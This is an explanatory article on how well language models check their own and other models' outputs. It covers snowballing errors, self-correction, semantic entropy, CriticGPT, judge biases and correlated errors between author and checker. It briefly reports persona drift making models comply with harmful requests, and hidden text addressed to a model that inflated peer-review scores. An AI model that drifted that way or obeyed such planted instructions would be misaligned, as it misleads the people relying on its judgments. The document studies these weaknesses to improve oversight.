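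They then tracked the models' position on this axis through long simulated conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about programming, but moved away from it in therapy-like emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Models far from the assistant end were more likely to go along with harmful requests. The two copies of Claude Opus 4 had also chosen a philosophical subject of this kind, although nobody has shown that their drift follows the same axis.

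The study also tested a remedy. If h is the model's internal state, v is the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ is the lowest value seen as normal, the software replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

If τ is 4 and the state's position along the axis, h·v, is 2.5, the software adds 1.5 in the assistant direction. If the position is 4 or more, the software changes nothing. This adjustment roughly halved the rate of harmful responses when users tried to push the models into another persona, with little or no loss of ability. The evidence comes from open models and mostly from simulated users, so it is not yet clear how much drift occurs in ordinary use of commercial products.

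Measuring drift in this way requires access to the model's internal states, which for commercial models usually only the provider has. Everyone else has to rely on the text. A checker that sees one reply at a time may accept every reply while the conversation moves steadily away from its task. To detect the drift, it needs the original instructions and some early replies for comparison.

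## What happens when a model continues from, or checks, its own mistakes

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, the same model answered correctly that 13 does not divide 9677.

The example comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues' *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). A model that checks its own work is the simplest case of one model checking another. The author and the checker have the same weights, so they lack the same facts. Any independence between them has to come from a different context or from random sampling.

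### Defending an early mistake

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Looking for factors or tracing a route takes many steps, and a model can't do them all before its first word, so that word was often a guess, and the explanation after it had to support that answer. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 40%.

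Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claim in each of its wrong explanations. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims, a miss rate of 13%, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. They call the recognised claims snowballed hallucinations, because these follow from an earlier mistake rather than from missing knowledge. The experiment didn't measure how often the models wrongly reject true claims, because it tested only claims from wrong explanations.

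Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. When a mistake occurred in the reasoning, it still usually led to further mistakes. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist.

Longer factual answers show a weaker version of the effect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured it in open Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false if the previous claim was false rather than true. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Hard topics also produce clusters of errors, but the effect remained when the comparison covered only answers with both true and false claims.

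Despite the paper's title, the bigger model was more accurate after both true and false claims. After a true claim, it made a false one 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After a false claim, the rates come to about 50% and 80%. An automatic checker labelled the claims and no human spot-checked its labels, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

### How many steps before the first mistake

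Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, and the length that the model completes with probability s is

ln(s)/ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how a small gain in per-step accuracy greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete. At p = 0.99, a model completes 69 steps half the time, and at p = 0.999 it completes 693. For a 90% success rate, these lengths fall to about 10 and 105 steps.

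Now suppose that p drops from 0.99 to 0.9 after the first mistake and stays there. The chance of a perfect run of 100 steps is still 37%, because the drop happens only after a mistake, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3. The drop makes no difference to a task that allows no mistakes, but it matters a lot if someone can correct them, because fixing the first mistake promptly may also prevent several later ones.

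Sinha and colleagues tested whether p falls by giving models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, that means an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step.

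A longer context makes some models less accurate even if it contains no errors. To measure the effect of errors separately, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so an inherited error did not itself lower the score. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

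The likely reason resembles the one for repetition loops: a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum.

With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removes the chains of thought from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. Telling models without reasoning to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing old turns from the context helped them, but an agent often needs its history, as the Claude Code bug described earlier showed.

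In real agent tasks, later steps usually depend on earlier results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses human labels for every step in 2,620 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. This figure includes inherited errors, such as a correctly calculated average of wrong figures, so it can't be compared with the self-conditioning results. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. The most common of these problems was a wrong intermediate result that affected later turns.

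However, one mistake does not always ruin a task, and even agents that eventually fail fix many of their mistakes. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found 381 local errors in 50 failed agent runs. The agents later repaired 205 of them, while 104 lasted until the end.

### Asking for a second look

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information. They prompted models for an answer, then for a review of that answer, then for a new answer based on the review. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

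| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column shows why earlier papers reported large gains. Their software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once the answer was right. Revision can't spoil a right answer under that rule, so even random guessing would raise a multiple-choice score. Without the rule, the models changed many right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did so especially often on the common-sense test, where the wrong options tend to look relevant and a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

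*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the two kinds of change. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate h is the share of right answers that it spoils. If the model's accuracy was a before the revision, it changes by

(1 − a)r − ah

Revision therefore does more harm than good once h exceeds r(1 − a)/a. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports recovery rates for mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 66% and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 94% and corrected 16.7%. GPT-3.5 could therefore spoil almost 14% of its right answers before revision became a net loss, but the DeepSeek model could spoil only about 1%. Any very accurate model has little room for such losses, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. The exact limit for the DeepSeek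 model is rough, since its recovery rate is based on only about 30 errors.

### The same error in someone else's text

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge, or because nothing leads it to use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguishes these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The "blind spot" is

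1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If accuracy falls from 80% to 28%, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so these models were often able to make the correction. Tsui traces the problem to post-training data. The typical example in several widely used collections contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contains 30 or more. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two reduced its blind spot by 76%.

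However, the 64.5% comes from planted errors, some of them trivial, so it doesn't show how many of its own mistakes a model would catch in a user's message. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

That is far below the 67% and 87% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The difference probably comes from the kind of error, because their questions led to hasty answers, and each false claim was easy to test once it stood alone. Someone who asks a fresh copy of the author model to review whole answers should expect a result closer to Tsui's. Adding "Wait" to every answer is not a safe shortcut either, since every reply in the test contained an error and the experiment can't show how many right answers the word would spoil. (Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text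 too highly, is a separate problem that a later section covers.)

### Models trained to revise

Huang and colleagues tested models that predate reasoning training. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer even if the model made a mistake and fixed it along the way, so it can make such corrections more common. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and some of them corrected a planted error slightly more often in their own reply than in a user's message.

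Developers have also trained models to revise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods, including SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning over several turns. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training on single steps. After a wrong step, the model learns to prefer a continuation that corrects the error over the wrong step it would otherwise have produced next.

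*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' chains of thought. Qwen3-4B backtracked and recovered in 43% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors on the first set, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer with the error still in the reasoning. A checker that judges an answer by the reasoning before it would wrongly mark these answers as incorrect.

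Ordinary reinforcement learning may also offer a model too few corrections to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that in models that work with both images and text, at most 0.3% of samples turned a wrong answer into a right one, even with a word such as "Wait" added. A model with 98% accuracy can gain at most two percentage points from revision but can lose far more, so anyone who lets a reasoning model revise its finished answers should measure how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones.

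### Verification questions without the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposes Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers the questions and revises the draft. In the "joint" version, the draft is still in the context when the model answers the questions. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate call without the draft, so it can't copy mistakes from it.

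When a user asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, it listed Hillary Clinton, but when asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. In tests of Llama 65B, an open model, only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

In the model's draft biographies, 55.9% of the facts were correct. This rose to 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version, and 71.4% when an extra step compared each answer with the draft. With that extra step, false facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while true facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Lists lost a larger share of their correct content. In the version that did best on birthplace questions, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but right names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

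An open question such as "Where was she born?" works better than a yes-or-no question such as "Was she born in New York?", because the model may just agree with what the second one states.

But hiding the draft doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. If the model never learned someone's birthday, it will guess again when asked separately, and if it learned a wrong date, its separate answer will confirm the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this problem in specialised fields such as engineering. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests, a system with web search still did better on very rare facts.

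### Comparing several answers

When a model guesses, it may guess differently the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation to detect errors. Software samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

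−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. The software flags a question when the entropy is above a chosen threshold. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the method detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities.

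Sampling several answers can also improve the answer itself. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each mathematics problem nine times and kept the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. Accuracy was only 83.0% when three copies of the model debated for two rounds, which also required nine answers.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Ten samples all give Sydney, so the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q each time, five samples will all contain it with probability q⁵. That is 0.2% for q = 0.3 but 77% for q = 0.95. The double check in the earlier SimpleQA experiment had the same weakness.

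Snowballed errors are also harder to detect with semantic entropy. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Once the first false claim is in the context, the model quickly becomes confident again. Testing each claim in a separate call, as the factored version of Chain-of-Verification does, at least removes that context.

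Ten samples also take about ten times as much compute as one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that needs less compute and estimates the entropy from the model's internal states. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the token probabilities of a single answer, and reports results statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several samples. Both methods still measure the model's own uncertainty, so they will tend to miss a false statement that the model makes confidently every time.

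## What a checking model catches and what it misses

In the earlier example, the checker that sometimes got stuck in a loop missed 28% of wrong answers. How useful such a checker is depends on how often the author model is wrong and how many correct answers the checker flags by mistake.

### What passes and what gets flagged

Let e be the author model's error rate, m the checker's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Out of all answers, the checker passes a share em that are wrong and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) that are correct. The error rate among the answers it passes is therefore

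em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

In the same way, the share of its flags that are false is (1 − e)f / ((1 − e)f + e(1 − m)). With a miss rate of 28% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the formulas give:

| Author model's error rate | Wrong share of passed answers | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 87% |

The checker catches 72% of the errors in every row, but when errors are rare, most of its flags are false, as with the loop detector described earlier. A person who reviews the flags in the last row will find that about seven out of eight are false, and may well start dismissing flags without reading them.

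A check helps only if wrong answers pass less often than correct ones (m < 1 − f). A checker that flags 40% of answers at random catches about 40% of the errors, but the answers it passes are as unreliable as before.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what share of wrong answers a checker misses or what share of correct ones it flags. If 1% of answers are wrong, a checker that passes everything is 99% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, gives enough detail to calculate both rates. Its judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, compared GPT-5.2's answers with reference answers, and people labelled 300 of the same answers. The judge was 92.67% accurate, and 7 of the 197 answers it passed (3.6%) were wrong. These figures imply that it missed 7 of 95 wrong answers and flagged 15 of 205 correct ones, so both rates were about 7%. If these rates held for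 a model that gives wrong answers 1% of the time, almost nine in ten flags would be false. Because the sample had only 95 wrong answers, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

### When verifying is easier than producing

Using one model to check another is most promising where verifying an answer takes much less work than producing it. Finding the factors of a large number may take thousands of divisions, but one multiplication confirms them. The author model also has to get every step right, while a checker can reject the answer after finding one fault. Approving an answer is harder because a fault could be in any step.

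This advantage depends on whether the checker can carry out the verifying step. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks and criticised each other's work. When the agents assessed only the text of a manuscript, they overlooked errors in the code behind it. Running the code and data caught flaws that they had missed.

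OpenAI tested the idea with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that lists faults in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug. They were asked to test each bug on an existing critic and make sure that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings were used to set the rewards in CriticGPT's reinforcement learning. Because the contractors had planted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique had to mention.

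In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". Its code tested whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so a file in the folder "/safedir2" would pass too. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole. It also objected that the function opened files for reading only, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

Raters who didn't know the source of a critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human contractor's in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, and in more than 80% on planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

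### Faults that the critic invents

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". The more claims a critique contains, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. They could adjust this balance. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

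reward score + w × number of highlighted passages

where the reward score comes from a model trained on the contractors' rankings. A larger w selects longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. Anyone who quotes a critic's miss rate should therefore quote its false alarm rate at the same setting.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and raters preferred the joint reviews about 60% of the time. The joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. In the formula, the contractor lowers f but does little to lower m, so the team will probably miss a bug that the critic overlooks.

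The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The flagged answers were clearly worse than average, although reading a critique may also lead a rater to give a lower score. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the rating didn't fall substantially, which is unsurprising when most of the answers are good.

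A checking model can use more of its knowledge when a developer asks it to look for specific faults than when it is asked for just a score. OpenAI also trained classifiers that only estimated whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic got only one attempt to find the bug, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the result. Verification may be easier than generation in principle, but a checker can still fail if it has only a small fraction of the compute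 used by the model that wrote the program.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

The strongest results from 2026 come from medical research. Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team built on a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers found 27% of the methodological errors, such as faulty randomisation, deliberately inserted into three clinical trial reports. Rust's team tested 15 language models, none of them specially trained for the task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half.

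The models might have remembered the old papers, so the team repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models couldn't look up the originals because they had no internet access. The best result was 99%.

The human figure understates what reviewers can do. Nobody had told the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-author of *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding and locating errors in scientific papers, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. The models had also learned trial standards that were not yet in general use in 2008.

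The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of the papers that the team had left unaltered. Not all of these were false alarms. The most common objection was that the conclusions went beyond the results, which can be true of a paper in a leading journal. Sometimes the reference data used to judge a model are wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a chemist, Sebastian Pios, who thought his model was mispredicting boiling points until he checked the original literature and found that the errors were in the standard database.

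The single-check formula still gives a rough idea of how many flags would be false. If 5% of papers have a serious flaw, and a checker misses 4% of flawed papers and flags 14% of sound ones, almost three quarters of its flags are false. If it flags 29% of sound papers instead, 85% of its flags are false. Such a checker is very useful to an author who wants a list of things to look at before submission, but much less suitable for rejecting papers automatically.

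The 4% may not apply to other work either. Trials follow strict rules, so departures from them are unusually easy to spot, and the errors were planted rather than made by a language model. Evidence on authors' own mistakes is less precise. According to Qazinform, 35% of 733 surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to a machine-learning conference told the organisers that a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. The survey can't measure how many errors the tool missed.

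### Questions the judge cannot answer

A model that has learned the rules for randomising a trial from published guidelines can check whether a trial followed them. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) compared model checkers' verdicts with human labels of correctness for 1,200 responses, and found that checking is weakest where the checker couldn't have answered the question itself. One question in the data asks for a comparison of three ways to account for a company's stake in another. A checker that confuses two of them has no basis for rejecting an answer that makes the same mistake.

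An average miss rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can correctly answer 80% of the questions in a test, and it misses 5% of the wrong answers to those questions and 60% of the wrong answers to the rest. If the author model's errors are spread evenly over the test, the judge misses 16% of them. But the author model will probably make most of its errors on the hard questions. If 70% of its errors are on questions the judge can't answer, the judge misses about 44% of them.

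*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal body for public procurement. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the models' work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may know more law, but a model will still have difficulty grading answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge.

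*No Free Labels* recommends giving the judge a correct reference answer, so that it can compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge. References seem to help even with writing, where there is no single right answer. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with those of 36 expert annotators and removed parts of the judge's instructions one at a time. A high-quality reference mattered more than the scoring rubric, and improved agreement by 36% in one setting. References are practical for benchmarks and training, where the same questions recur. In everyday use, someone who had the correct answer wouldn't need the author model, so the nearest substitute is a source document or a program that tests the result.

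Having a checking model repeat its judgment is no substitute for comparing that judgment with a reference. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the ratings that two locally run models and nine people gave the same 300 responses. The people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. According to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the models' scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with the human ratings.

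### Length, order and style

Judges also respond to features that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) cites earlier work on two of these, the order in which a judge receives two answers (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and their length (Dubois and colleagues, 2024). Order is easy to test by swapping the answers. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdict depends on position. A common precaution is to ask in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

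Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* did this in its test of an AI dental hygiene coach. But separate scores are less sensitive to differences between answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, and the scores bunched near the top and changed from one random draw to the next. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so the two answers tied in more than 40% of pairs. With InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model, they tied in 69%.

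The effects of length and style are harder to remove, because a longer answer may really be more complete. Style also affects which critique a human rater likes, which is partly why McAleese and colleagues preferred planted bugs to simple preference votes. The text under review can also contain instructions to the judge. *Just Ask the Model* cites experiments in which invisible text addressed to the model raised a manuscript's scores in simulated peer review.

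Such influences help explain why judge models' agreement with people varies by task. Strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time in the work by Zheng and colleagues, but in a 2024 comparison GPT-4 agreed with people on the quality of dialogue only about 66% of the time.

### Five criteria that behave like one

Developers often try to control a judge with a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges follow it. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each one, a judge compared a model's answer with a standard answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If the judge bases its verdict on the rubric, a formula such as

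overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style

should predict it. Feuer and colleagues fitted the weights β to the scores, and also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products. They then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% with reasoning, about 60% without |
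| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% with reasoning, 87% to 91% without |

At the same time, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Some correlation is natural, since a better model tends to be better in several respects, but correctness and conciseness are different qualities, and with correlations this high the five scores contain little more information than one. A low mark for correctness may then reflect only the judge's low overall rating of the answer. *Just Ask the Model* mentions that models' ratings of research papers also tend to move together across criteria and fall within a narrow range.

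The published ranking hides all this because Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses and then into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After the conversion, the same kind of formula explains 99.8% of the variation, so the ranking looks almost free of noise. When Feuer and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, scoring one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the order of the models stayed the same.

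Failure to follow the rubric is one of the few weaknesses that show signs of improvement. GPT-4o-mini followed the rubric more closely than the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, and reasoning helped both open models, though all four judges are now old or small. There is less evidence that newer models are less sensitive to order, length or style. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists order bias and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, but it relies on earlier studies, so it doesn't show how strong these effects are in the leading models of late 2026. Models have improved far more clearly at finding errors, as the clinical trials show. It is still sensible to swap the order of two answers and judge them again, since this takes only one more call.

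### A model judge and human editors on the same task

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) allows a comparison between a model judge and human judges. King and Worthington work at the Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics well to review draft papers. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs by rapidPeer's criteria and preferred the AI review 100% of the time. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

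Three editors and ten pairs make 30 judgments, and 87% of 30 is about 26. If the judgments were independent, the true rate at which editors prefer the AI reviews would probably lie between about 70% and 95%. But if all three editors judged the same ten pairs, one weak human review could account for three of the votes for the AI reviews. Treating the sample as ten observations widens the range to roughly 56% to 97%. The preference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

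GPT-5.5 may also have agreed with the editors more than the figures of 100% and 87% suggest, because four dissenting votes could give the human review a majority in at most two of the ten pairs, and perhaps in none. However, a judge that always picked the AI review without reading either one would have matched the editors equally well. Distinguishing such a judge from a discerning one requires pairs in which the human review is better, and this sample has at most two.

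In a newsletter about the paper, Musgrave objects that the judges could not see the papers under review, so they could assess whether a criticism was clear and thorough, but not whether it was true. This gap is serious because CriticGPT's longer critiques also contained more invented bugs, which a reader without the code could not have noticed. Musgrave also points out that there was no placebo test to separate form from substance. For instance, a model could rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content, to see whether they start to win. Using a judge from a different company than the reviewer reduces the risk of self-preference (covered in the next section), but the judge may still favour the general style of AI writing.

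Earlier comparisons cited by King and Worthington had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The models, journals and measures of quality all differed, so these results don't settle whether AI or human reviews are better. Researchers would learn more by planting false criticisms in some of the reviews, giving the judges the papers as well, and counting how many false criticisms the model and the editors each missed.

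## Whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the author

In the earlier example, 10% of answers were wrong and the checker missed 10% of those, so 1% of all answers were wrong and still passed. That figure assumes that the two models fail independently, but two language models may well do badly on the same questions or have learned the same false claims.

### Phi and the joint miss rate

Phi (φ) is a standard measure of correlation between two yes-or-no properties. To calculate it for an author and a checker, a tester takes a set of questions and records two things about each: whether the author answers it wrongly, and whether the checker would pass a wrong answer to it. (Where the author is right, the tester has to get a wrong answer from somewhere else.) Let e be the share of questions with the first property, m the share with the second, and j the share with both. Then

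φ = (j − em) / √(e(1 − e)m(1 − m))

The numerator is the difference between the actual joint share and the one that independence predicts, so φ is 0 for independent models. It is 1 if the checker would miss errors on exactly the questions the author gets wrong. Solving for j gives the joint miss rate, the share of all answers that are wrong and still pass:

j = em + φ√(e(1 − e)m(1 − m))

When both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09:

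| φ | Wrong and passed, out of all answers | Share of the author's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 73% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average φ of about 0.39 between pairs of judges in its panel. This value is only an illustration, since φ between a particular author and its checker could be much lower or higher. At 0.39, a checker with a tested miss rate of 10% would let through almost half of this author's errors.

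φ can also be well below 1 when the overlap is complete. If the author is wrong on 10% of questions and the checker would miss errors on only 2%, φ can't exceed 0.43, even if the author gets all of those 2% wrong. For this reason, j is worth reporting along with φ.

φ can be positive even if the models share no specific misconception. Suppose that 80% of the questions are easy and each model fails on 2% of these and 42% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Both overall rates are still 10%, but j is 3.6% and φ is 0.28. The wrong answers get through whatever the cause, but the choice of remedy depends on it. Another model of similar ability may not share a specific misconception, but it will probably also fail more often on the hard questions.

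### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's Helm (71 models). For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same option.

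On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random picks among them would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random picks would agree in 12.7% of cases, but the models agreed in 42.3%. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance on both leaderboards.

Random picking is a low baseline because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Many questions have one wrong option that a careless reader would choose, and two people who both got such a question wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key raise the measured agreement too, because two models that both found the right answer would count as sharing an error. So the figures overstate how much of the agreement is peculiar to language models. Agreement on answers that really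 are wrong is still a problem for a checker, whatever its cause.

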